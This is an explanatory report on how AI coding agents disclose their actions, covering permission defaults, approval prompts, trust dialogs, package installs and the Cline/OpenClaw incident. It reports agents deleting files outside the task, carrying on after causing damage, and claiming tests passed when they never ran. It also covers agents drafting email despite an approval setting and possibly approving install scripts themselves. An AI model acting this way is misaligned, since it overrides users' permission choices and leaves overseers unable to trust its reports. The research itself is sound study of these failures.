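Kenney rejected the word "spyware", and Pieter Arntz, who wrote the Malwarebytes article, thought it unfair. But Arntz also thought that Anthropic had no excuse for installing the manifests silently, and that the manifests gave attackers more to exploit. Hanff is more careful in the body of his post than in its title, and calls the bridge a dormant "spyware capability".

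"Spyware" is the wrong word on the evidence, because it normally means software that secretly collects information, and nobody showed that the helper had collected any. The word also gave Anthropic's defenders an easy claim to rebut, when the better-supported complaint was that Claude Desktop had changed other companies' software without telling the user.

### The case for registering in advance

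Desktop apps normally communicate with browser extensions through native messaging, which only works if the app writes a manifest file. Chrome reads this file when it starts, so according to Anthropic, users who enable Claude Code's integration may have to restart Chrome before it detects the extension. If the manifest is already there, a new extension can connect without a restart. Malwarebytes mentions that some users had been copying Claude Code's manifest into other browsers by hand, which suggests that people wanted Claude to work in browsers such as Brave.

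Password managers were doing much the same thing years earlier. In March 2023, a user complained on 1Password's forum that the app had created folders for browsers that weren't on the computer, including Vivaldi, Arc and test versions of Chrome and Edge (404, 2023, *1password creating folders for browsers that I have not installed*). A 1Password employee replied that it could be tricky to tell which browsers someone had, and that users might face a lot of work if they later switched browsers. Another thread, *Auto generated application support folders*, lists nine such folders that the app created whenever it launched.

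So Claude Desktop's method was not unusual, and anyone who objects to it should also object to 1Password's. But people who install a password manager mostly expect it to fill in passwords in their browser, whereas someone can use Claude Desktop for months just to chat. 1Password staff also said they created the files for browsers their product supports, while most of the browsers Claude Desktop registered with were unsupported, according to Anthropic's documentation.

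A simple solution to the practical difficulty is to ask users which browsers to connect. In KeePassXC, a free password manager, users tick a box to enable browser integration and then select the browsers that have the extension. RPTU's *Activate browser integration*, a university guide to the program, instructs users to install the extension before enabling integration. This takes a few clicks, and the app doesn't have to guess which browsers are on the machine.

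Anthropic now does something similar in Claude Code. As of November 2026, Anthropic says Claude Code detects the extension and then sets up the connection, including in Brave, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. If Claude needs a browser and the extension is missing, Claude Code offers to install it, and the user can choose "Not now" or "Don't ask again". Claude Code also ignores any setting in a project's settings file that would turn the integration on, so a downloaded project can't connect Claude to the user's browser.

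### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to Hanff's findings. Malwarebytes looked for a reply, found none and asked the company for a response. Five days later, eWeek still knew of no public comment. Hanff wrote in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post* that Anthropic had not answered his messages either. He sent the company a cease-and-desist notice, which argued that the installation broke EU and Maltese law and gave it 72 hours to issue an update that removed the manifests.

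It isn't clear what came of the notice. By early December 2026 Hanff had moved on to other posts on his blog, That Privacy Guy, such as *Using Claude to reclaim privacy by replacing mobile apps*, and the blog's list of related posts included nothing further about the dispute.

Antiy CERT wrote in June that Anthropic had since added an authorisation switch or pop-up, but gave no source or version number. The release notes Anthropic published for Claude Desktop between 5 and 23 June don't mention one, though an earlier or later update could have added it. Antiy may have meant the Claude in Chrome switch in the app's settings. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, as of November 2026, users have to turn on this switch, install the extension and then enable browser use for each conversation. That gives them a real choice about whether Claude uses their browser. The guide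 doesn't mention the manifests, so it doesn't show whether the switch also controls them.

The same help page says the extension isn't supported in any Chromium-based browser except Chrome, but Claude Code's documentation lists Edge as supported and describes how to connect four more browsers. A user checking which browsers Anthropic's software might affect would get a different answer from each page.

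Anthropic did make one change that reduces the need for a bridge. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* announced that Cowork, the agent in Claude Desktop for general office tasks, could open websites in its own browser. This browser needs no extension, and according to Anthropic it can't see the logins saved in the user's own browser unless the user imports them. But if the user signs in to a site inside it, Claude keeps that access for later Cowork sessions on the same computer.

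Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude now has its own browser* that the new browser arrived switched on and that users can go back to the extension in the settings. People who already used Claude in Chrome keep it as their default. Anthropic presented the browser as a convenience and did not connect it with Hanff's complaint. It still offers Claude in Chrome for tasks that depend on the user's own tabs and accounts, so Claude Desktop still has a reason to register with browsers. Anthropic has not explained whether Claude Desktop now waits to register until the user asks.

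## What does an agent show the user before and after it acts?

A maker can list in advance what its installer will do, but during a task the model chooses the actions. The user learns of an action beforehand only if the harness pauses it and shows an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe three guardrails that determine whether this happens: policies on built-in tools, filters on the text of shell commands, and sandboxes.

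### The three guardrails

The harness carries out the built-in tools' edits itself, so its policies can allow an edit, refuse it or require the user's approval, and they can treat the project folder differently from the rest of the disk. But these policies don't cover shell commands, so an agent that is blocked from reading a file with a built-in tool can often print it with `cat`. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and 77 involved a loophole like this.

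The harness filters shell commands by comparing the text of each one with a list of patterns, then runs the command, blocks it or asks the user. Users of Claude Code can add their own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore overrides a rule that allows one of those commands.

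Filters are weak because many different commands have the same effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't block `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that calls `os.remove`. A command's effect can also change greatly with its arguments, and attackers have added arguments to allowed commands to make them write files or run other code. Anthropic cautions that a deny rule matches a command only as written, and points users to the sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the wording.

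The wording matters much less with a sandbox, because the limits apply to whatever the command tries to reach. But ordinary work often has to go outside those limits. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Harnesses then usually offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent can still delete the project it is working on.

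### The defaults in six harnesses

The table shows the defaults that Zhong and colleagues recorded for six harnesses in spring 2026.

| Harness | Built-in tools, project files | Built-in tools, files elsewhere | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 rules | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 rules | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
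| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 rules | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 rules | Off unless the user turns it on |

The same edit could therefore trigger a prompt in one tool but not in another. Cursor's built-in tools could change files outside the project without prompting the user, while Copilot showed a prompt before editing even a project file. Codex relied more on its sandbox than on prompts, so its users mostly learned about a command only after the sandbox had blocked it.

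Zhong and colleagues also counted how often four command-line agents prompted the user during 112 one-step tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. On average, Codex prompted the user 0.4 times per task, Claude Code 0.9 times, Copilot CLI 1.3 times and Gemini CLI 2.2 times. The test program selected "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a more cautious user would have seen more prompts. Gemini CLI prompted the most but completed only 75% of the tasks, mainly because its policy blocks access to paths outside the project.

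The Claude Code row is out of date. In March, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so the user no longer sees routine prompts.

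Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Enterprise plans and API keys as exceptions that start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code still asks for permission. A newer version of Anthropic's security page lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions and doesn't mention those exceptions. The other five makers may also have changed their defaults since the spring.

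Anthropic told users about the switch to auto mode. The first time a session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows a notice linking to the documentation. In VS Code the notice stays until the user dismisses it, but in a terminal it appears once, at the top of the session. People who had chosen another default kept it, and Claude Code asked them once whether they wanted to change. Anyone can switch back with a keystroke, and the status bar shows which mode is on.

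The display is less reliable for people who follow a session from a phone or browser. Anthropic acknowledges that when someone at the computer switches to the mode that skips nearly all checks, the remote display still shows the earlier mode.

Anthropic justifies the new default by arguing that automatic review catches more dangerous commands than people do. That may well be right, but users don't learn what the agent did from a check that runs in their place. A developer in auto mode finds out from text scrolling past or from whatever record remains afterwards.

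### Why a command doesn't disclose its effects

Manual approval has its own problem, because the prompt shows a command but the user needs to know what it will do. In the `cargo build` example from Zhong and colleagues, the user would see the exact command but have no way to tell that a malicious dependency was about to read their SSH key.

The command `python3 setup.py` looks just as routine, and approving it authorises any code in that file. A careful user could read the file first, but checking `cargo build` the same way would mean reading the build scripts of every dependency.

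Longer commands show the user more but can be harder to follow. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file outside the project. Codex generated a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement with `sed -i` (a command that edits files in place) and searched the file for the result. The user had to approve the whole script to change one word. A prompt that named the file and showed the change would have been shorter.

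Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let it make any later in-place edit with that command without asking, not just the one the user had in mind. A rule limited to the exact script would have been little use, because an agent is unlikely to write the same script twice.

Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects to test coding agents. In each one, a harmless-looking routine command, such as a code formatter or a cleanup script, also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. Claude Code and Copilot CLI each failed to prevent the damage in ten projects. Gemini CLI failed in nine and never managed to run the command in the other two. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked whether to run it outside. It showed the user the command and the purpose of the task but did not mention the files that would be lost.

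This experiment doesn't show what a person would have done, because a program answered the prompts. In the two exceptions, Claude Code decompiled one project's program before running it, and Copilot CLI read another project's packaging scripts. Each then asked the user how to proceed. So an agent that investigates before running a command can sometimes discover its effects, at least in projects of 10 to 41 lines.

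An approved command can also do more than users may assume. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. But Anthropic explains that this boundary only triggers a prompt, and that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. The text in a prompt can also differ from what runs, and a study that Anthropic commissioned in 2026 made them differ on purpose.

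### What trusting a folder authorises

Before work begins, some harnesses show a broader prompt for the user to confirm that they trust the folder. This matters because a project downloaded from a stranger can contain settings for the agent as well as code, and those settings can specify extra programs for the agent to start.

Google's *Trusted Folders* describes how Gemini CLI asks whether the user trusts a folder. If the user does, the agent loads the project's settings and environment variables, connects to MCP servers and makes custom commands available. Trust can also reduce the number of later prompts, because auto-approval works only in trusted folders. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned auto-approval on.

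Before the user decides whether to trust a folder, Gemini CLI scans it and lists its commands, MCP servers, skills and hooks (scripts that can change how the agent behaves). It also warns about project settings that would approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. This is much more informative than only asking "Do you trust this folder?", although users can't tell from an MCP server's name what the server will do once it starts. The larger problem is that Google leaves the whole feature off by default, so users who haven't found the setting never see the list.

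Trust can also extend further than the user expects. One option is to trust the parent folder, which covers every folder inside it, presumably including projects the user downloads there later. If Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, the editor's trust setting takes priority over the tool's own saved list.

Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that VS Code keeps tasks and debugging off until the user trusts a folder, because both can run programs from the project. A developer might click "trust" just to start the debugger. If Gemini CLI is connected to the editor, the same click would also determine what the agent may load.

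Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. Anthropic's security page explains when the dialog appears but doesn't list what accepting it authorises. MCP servers defined in the project have a separate approval prompt, which gives users a more specific choice. If someone starts Claude Code in their home folder, their answer to the trust dialog lasts only for that session, so they can't permanently trust everything in that folder with one click.

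A project's settings can also affect how often Claude Code asks for permission. According to Anthropic, a settings file in the project can start terminal sessions in a mode that lets Claude Code edit project files, and delete them with `rm`, without asking. The file can't select auto mode or the mode that skips nearly all checks. That limit is sensible, but a person who opens a colleague's project would hardly expect the colleague's settings to affect how often they're asked for permission.

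### How permission settings worked in practice

Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested whether the settings in five commercial agents did what their labels suggested. The agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up each agent with a fresh account in a clean environment, gave it access to a Gmail account or a local folder, and asked it to do tasks under each setting. Then they withdrew the access and checked whether it had really ended.

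Users could set each of Claude's Gmail actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

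An unsent draft does no harm, and a person who asks for a draft has arguably consented to one. But the user had selected a setting that was supposed to make Claude ask first, and the only way to stop Claude from deciding for itself was to block the tool entirely.

After a user let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened, contrary to the app's own warning. As far as the researchers could tell, the user had to change permissions in the operating system or uninstall the app. Informed consent requires that people can withdraw their agreement, and few users would guess that an old conversation still had access to their files.

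In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers couldn't turn these requests off. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser for which the user could set no permissions, and it opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

Codex was the most transparent of the five about automatic review. It had a labelled setting that was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't accept automatic review for file edits and still approve network access personally.

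Two researchers made these observations of products from two companies, and only Codex is mainly a coding agent. The products have also changed. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so "Needs approval" may work differently now.

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, to see whether better designs exist. Twelve reduced the number of decisions users have to make, eleven defined their rules formally, and twelve enforced permissions without leaving the decision to a model, so that the same rule would always produce the same result. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and the commercial agents generally did this better. But the commercial agents lacked a middle option between answering constant prompts and handing the decisions to a reviewer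 that users can hardly see or control.

### What 290 reports of misuse reveal

The most detailed evidence of what goes wrong comes from the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

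They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone had demonstrated an attack) and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. Their figures on causes cover all 290 reports, but their figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each harm figure leaves out reports that didn't contain the relevant information.

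| Finding | Figure | What it is a share or count of |
|---|---|---|
| The harm reached outside the project | 42% | Incidents and exploits with known scope |
| The user could not fully recover what was lost | 40% | Incidents and exploits with known recoverability |
| The agent carried on as if nothing was wrong | 68% | Incidents and exploits with a known reaction |
| The agent misdescribed what had happened | 11% | Incidents and exploits with a known reaction |
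| An uninformative approval prompt contributed | 31 reports | All 290 reports |
| Auto-approval contributed | 80 reports | All 290 reports |

The harm outside projects affected system files, personal files and secrets such as passwords about equally. While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the configuration of every other server. Another agent was trying to fix a missing header file, a small piece of code that a compiler needs, and removed the entire set of compiling tools. Neither user could have expected these effects from the small task they had requested.

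The 40% consists of 23% in which the data was gone completely and 17% in which the user got some of it back. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups.

Auto-approval contributed to more than twice as many reports as uninformative prompts did. Showing no prompt may be worse than showing a poor one, but people who report lost files are also more likely to mention that they had turned prompts off than to criticise a prompt's wording. Some of the 290 reports have more than one cause, so the counts overlap. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105.

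These figures don't show how often agents cause harm, because people don't file GitHub issues about sessions in which nothing was damaged, and Zhong and colleagues had no count of all the sessions in which something could have gone wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each tool and where they post complaints. The 42% likewise can't be read as the share of agents' mistakes that reach outside the project, because people are probably more likely to post publicly about damage to personal files than about damage to a file they can restore in seconds.

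Harm that nobody notices is especially likely to be missing from the reports. Among reports where the user's awareness was known, the user noticed the harm immediately in 83% and never found out in 8%. The reports in that 8% came from security researchers and typically described attacks that secretly copied login credentials. Victims can't report a theft they don't know about, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher. The reports do establish which kinds of failure happen, including several that approval prompts don't reveal.

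### What the user can check afterwards

After an agent finishes a task, the user can usually look at a diff, which shows line by line how files have changed. This works well for code because most developers keep their projects in Git, which tracks versions of files. They can compare the agent's work with the previous version or restore that version.

Git tracks only the files the user has added to it. It doesn't record changes outside the project, and developers often set it to ignore files that hold passwords and keys. A diff would therefore show a function the agent added to the project but not its edit to the user's shell configuration. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can overwrite or delete. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, partly to record the changes that Git doesn't.

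The harness's log covers more of the session because it lists every tool call, in any folder. For a shell command, though, it records only the command and the text the command printed. If `cargo build` prints nothing about the SSH key, the key won't appear in the log. Transcripts have the same limitation, and they are long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined recorded sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 actions per session.

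The remaining source is the agent's own summary, which is short, readable and on the screen when the user comes back. Many people probably read only this summary.

### How accurate are the agent's own reports?

After an agent causes harm, its summary often fails to tell the user. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing was wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. In another 21%, the agent recognised the damage and apologised. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps that didn't exist. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a public report can't show whether the model intended to deceive.

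Those cases all come from reports of misuse. Three papers from autumn 2026 examine more ordinary work and find that summaries leave out a lot and are wrong fairly often.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final reports with logs in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to leave out many actions, because one that mentioned them all would be as long as the log and nobody would read it. It is more worrying that a user can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

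They also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. This is bad for disclosure because users most need to hear about the departures. Suppose an agent plans to install a package in the project, fails, and installs it for the whole computer instead. A report that follows the plan would leave out the change that affects everything outside the project.

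In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. They recorded agents working on 37 programming tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. A language model then tried to answer the questions from different records of the same work. It got 52.0% right from the agent's reports alone, 73.6% from everything that had appeared in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record, which includes material the user doesn't normally see.

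In one task, the agent found that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could crash the website when the user returned on another device, but it didn't explain this in its progress reports. When the researchers asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. Users could therefore get most of the information by asking, but a user who hasn't heard of a problem has no reason to ask about it.

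The reports' brevity explains only part of the gap. When a model rewrote them at the same length with access to the full record, readers recovered about eight percentage points more. Two human annotators estimated that for over half of the missing information, the report had mentioned the subject without enough detail to answer the question. Adding evidence, such as which test the agent ran and what it covered, helped, but adding another bare mention made no measurable difference.

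Summaries also contain claims that the logs don't support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 summaries from SWE-chat against the logs and found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unsupported if the logs contradicted it or didn't fully establish it, so not all of these claims were false. One researcher labelled the summaries and another verified the labels.

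Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims by type. Users had challenged each of these, and the agent had then admitted the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported that it was "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. Another declared a set of checks "All clean" after running a command that cut the checking program's output to a single line, which showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors.

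Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar cases when they compared claims with logs by hand. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Both of these studies use SWE-chat, so they aren't independent. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions in the version that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the results mostly describe one harness. That version also covers fifteen models, and newer ones may report more accurately. Most of the examples concern whether code worked, not what changed on the user's computer. Still, if an agent's reports on its assigned task are unreliable, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful in reporting a side effect that nobody mentioned.

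Software can catch some of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a checker, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to look for them. A harness could run such a check before showing the summary.

But the checker can only compare a report with what the harness recorded, and all three studies measured reports against the same kind of record. In the `cargo build` example, the summary "The build succeeded" would pass because it is true and matches the log. To tell the user about the stolen key, the harness would need a record of which files the command had opened.

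## What does the user agree to when an agent installs a package?

Suppose a coding agent is about to run `pip install datasette llm` and the harness asks the user for approval. The prompt contains two package names. If the user agrees, Python's standard package manager, pip, determines which other packages those two need, where to download them and which versions to use. It may also run code from some of them during installation. The user therefore approves the installation before pip has determined what it will install or where it will come from.

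### From a package name to files on disk

The user usually asks for a feature, such as reading spreadsheets, and the agent chooses a package that provides it. If the install command doesn't specify a version, pip installs the latest one that fits the project's other requirements, according to pip's documentation.

An agent can also write a version into the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies, and that version may be an old one from its training data. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency, and ran each task three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

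Most of these cases involved GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs that normally run on GitHub's servers. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent declared an outdated version for Python or JavaScript packages, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest release. Only 17 runs involved JavaScript, however.

Both agents sometimes deliberately chose an old version for compatibility, and DeepSeek once saw the newest release of a database driver but picked an older one "for predictability". Users might well have agreed with these choices, but they can't tell from a version number whether the agent chose it for a reason or just remembered it.

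pip then looks for each package in a registry, an online collection of packages. The default is PyPI, but a command or a project's requirements file can add others. pip gives none of them priority. It checks them all and takes the best match by version number, so a registry that a developer added for one private package can end up supplying a package that everyone expected to come from PyPI. In a search of GitHub, Bagmar and Saraf found in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) that more than 6,900 requirements files add a registry, a rough count that includes copies of the same projects. If the agent runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`, the prompt shows neither the registries nor the packages.

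Installing a package also installs its transitive dependencies, the packages that its own dependencies need. Willison (2026) tried a new pip command on two harmless packages: Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line tool for using language models. The command produced a 519-line lock file listing the exact version of every package pip would install. Each package takes up several lines, so the file lists far fewer than 519 packages, but still many more than the two that an approval prompt would show. The number of dependencies can grow even faster in JavaScript projects. Bagmar and Saraf cite an older study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that someone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

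Installing these packages may also run code from them. A Python package can come as a wheel, which pip mostly just unpacks, or as source code, which pip has to build first. The build runs code that the package's author wrote. Pip's *Secure installs* warns that a default installation involves running arbitrary code from packages, and it documents an option, `--only-binary :all:`, that refuses source packages.

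Packages on npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, can include install scripts. GitHub, which runs npm, points out that several popular packages rely on these scripts for legitimate reasons. A script might, for example, compile part of a package for the user's type of computer. Until July 2026, `npm install` ran the scripts of every transitive dependency by default, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

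Finally, the package manager writes to disk. npm normally puts packages in the project folder, but the `-g` option installs them globally, where every project can use them. pip installs into whichever Python environment is active, which may belong to one project or be shared by many. Upgrading a package in a shared environment removes the old version, which may break another project that needs it. pip's `--break-system-packages` option lets it change a Python installation that the operating system manages, and the option's name warns users of the risk only if they read the whole command.

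An experienced developer who approves the install has plausibly agreed to nearly all of this, but someone who can't program may have agreed only to install Datasette, or just to get a working project.

### What package managers show in advance

Some package managers list the changes before making them. If a program needs other packages, apt, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu Linux, lists them, shows the download size and the disk space needed, and asks whether to continue. A coding agent's approval prompt leaves out most of this. But apt doesn't list the packages' own scripts, which run with administrator rights. An agent would also probably use apt's `-y` option, which answers yes in advance, because waiting for an answer could hold up the task.

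pip and npm don't ask, but both have a `--dry-run` option that lists what they would install. pip can also save the list as a structured report, which a harness could use to build a more informative prompt.

A dry run isn't always safe, however. pip sometimes has to build a source package to find out its dependencies, and building can run arbitrary code, as zahlman explains in *Python packaging*. The problem is smaller when the registry supplies the list of dependencies separately. Since version 25.3, pip no longer downloads the full package for a dry run in that case, according to its release announcement.

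| Package manager | Lists changes before installing | Packages' own code during installation |
|---|---|---|
| apt | Yes, and asks if the user didn't name all the packages | Runs |
| pip | Only with `--dry-run` | Runs when pip builds a source package |
| npm 12 (July 2026) | Only with `--dry-run` | Blocked unless allowed |
| pnpm 11 and later | Not by default | Blocked unless allowed; otherwise the installation fails |

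npm's default is new. With version 12, which GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless someone has explicitly allowed them. It also stopped fetching dependencies from Git repositories and web addresses outside the registry without permission. Users can run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` to see which packages have scripts awaiting approval, as described in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). People who still use npm 11 get the old behaviour, with warnings from version 11.16.0 onwards.

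This gives users a chance to refuse a script before it runs, which they rarely had before. But one person's approval may also apply on other people's computers. npm saves the approvals in the project's `package.json` file, and GitHub recommends committing that file, which shares it with everyone who works on the project. Someone who downloads the project would presumably inherit its author's approvals without being asked.

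An agent could also approve the scripts itself. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that pnpm, an alternative to npm, stops with an error if a package has a script that nobody has allowed. A person should notice the error, but an agent may treat it as one more to fix. As Kochan notes in *pnpm 11.0*, users can now name the packages to approve in the command, without being asked. An agent can use the same command, and if the harness lets the command run without asking the user, the agent will have given the consent that was meant to come from a person.

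pnpm's approvals apply to a package by name, not to the text of its script. They therefore cover scripts that don't exist yet, like the "always allow" buttons in coding agents. pnpm's maintainers advise caution when updating a trusted package with an install script, because an attacker may have taken it over.

### How a Cline release installed a second agent

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, the command-line version of an open-source coding agent. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the attacker's only change was to add an install script containing the command `npm install -g openclaw@latest`.

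Anyone who installed this version and let the script run also got a global installation of OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent unrelated to Cline. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release, so users would not have noticed any difference when they ran it.

Cline's maintainers stopped supporting the version after about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft's security researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

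It is less clear how much harm this did. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security firm, considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. Cline also stresses that the release delivered no malicious code. Krebs on Security (2026) describes thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw that had "full system access", which sounds too strong for a program that was on the disk but, as far as anyone has reported, not running.

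Still, nobody disputes that users hadn't consented. The advisory describes the OpenClaw installation as not "authorized or intended", and tells users to uninstall it separately because updating Cline doesn't remove it. A user who never heard of the incident could have kept a second agent on their computer indefinitely, available to any person or program that started it.

An approval prompt would not have helped, because a user who had asked an agent to install Cline would have seen `npm install -g cline`, the right command for the right package. Like Cursor with the tampered extension, Cline couldn't have disclosed a script it didn't know about. Only the package manager, npm, had the script before it ran, and at the time npm ran such scripts without prompting the user.

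Newer package manager defaults would probably have protected most people. npm 12 should have blocked the script, and a user who then looked at the script would have had good reason to wonder why Cline needed OpenClaw. pnpm now also waits until a version has been public for a day before installing it, and the tampered version was current for only a third of that time.

### Agents that install outdated packages without a warning

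A genuine package with no install script can still put the user at risk if the installed version has a security flaw that the maintainers have fixed in a later one. Bagmar and Saraf tested what agents do when a project specifies such a version.

The researchers created projects that pinned ten widely used Python packages, including `requests` and `cryptography`, to old versions (required those exact versions). Each version had a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. The projects' instructions did not draw attention to the versions. The agent received an ordinary request to read the project files, set up an environment in the project folder, install all the dependencies and check that the project worked.

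The researchers ran each project three times under nine configurations, which combined four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) with various models. In all 270 runs, the agent installed the vulnerable version.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that mentioned the flaw, and it did so after the installation. It warned the user in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code but in only 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven configurations never gave a warning, so the user would have learned of the problem in 43 of the 270 runs.

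The agents arguably did exactly what the user wanted. Developers pin versions so that a project works the same way on every computer, and an agent that ignored the pins might break it. But an agent can follow a pin and still mention that the version is unsafe. Bagmar and Saraf count a warning after installation as a failure, which seems too harsh for this test. An outdated package usually does nothing harmful while it's being installed, so a user who hears about the flaw a minute later can still update the package before relying on the project. The same delay would make a warning about a malicious install script nearly useless.

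Bagmar and Saraf report that the models could describe these flaws when asked about them directly, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their silence. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately with an old version of the package `urllib3`. Without special instructions, it refused to install the package in 2 of 10 runs. When they told it to check every version against known flaws and not to install a vulnerable one without a warning, it refused in all 10 runs, named the flaw and asked how to proceed.

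That result comes from one model and one package, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. It also depends on how the instructions are worded. Three Codex models received general security instructions about package names and sources but still installed the same old version of `urllib3`, because the instructions didn't mention checking versions.

A model can therefore have information that would affect the user's decision, but that the user never sees in the default workflow, much as Xu and colleagues found with agents' reports. The harness's maker could partly close this gap by including the request to check versions in its standing instructions to the model.

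However, an instruction works only if the model knows about the flaw. In another experiment, Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to create new projects and install 20 vulnerable versions from each of three package collections. With pip and with Cargo, the package manager for Rust, neither model mentioned any of the flaws. Opus 4.8 had given a warning in 28 of 30 earlier runs in Claude Code. The later test drew on a set of advisories compiled in 2026, and if many of those were recent, Opus may never have learned about them. The request was also worded differently, which could explain some of the change.

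npm behaved differently from pip and Cargo because it checks for known flaws by itself and prints a report after installing. Opus passed the warning on to the user in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. So even when a package manager prints the relevant fact, it may reach the model and go no further. A harness could show npm's warning directly to the user, and for pip and Cargo it could look up each version in a database of flaws before installing. None of the four harnesses in the study did such a lookup.

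People also choose vulnerable versions. Bagmar and Saraf cite Singla and colleagues, who examined 117,062 dependency changes and found that agents selected a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for human developers. The difference is modest, but a developer who picks a version knows they made a choice, while the user of an agent may not know the agent made one.

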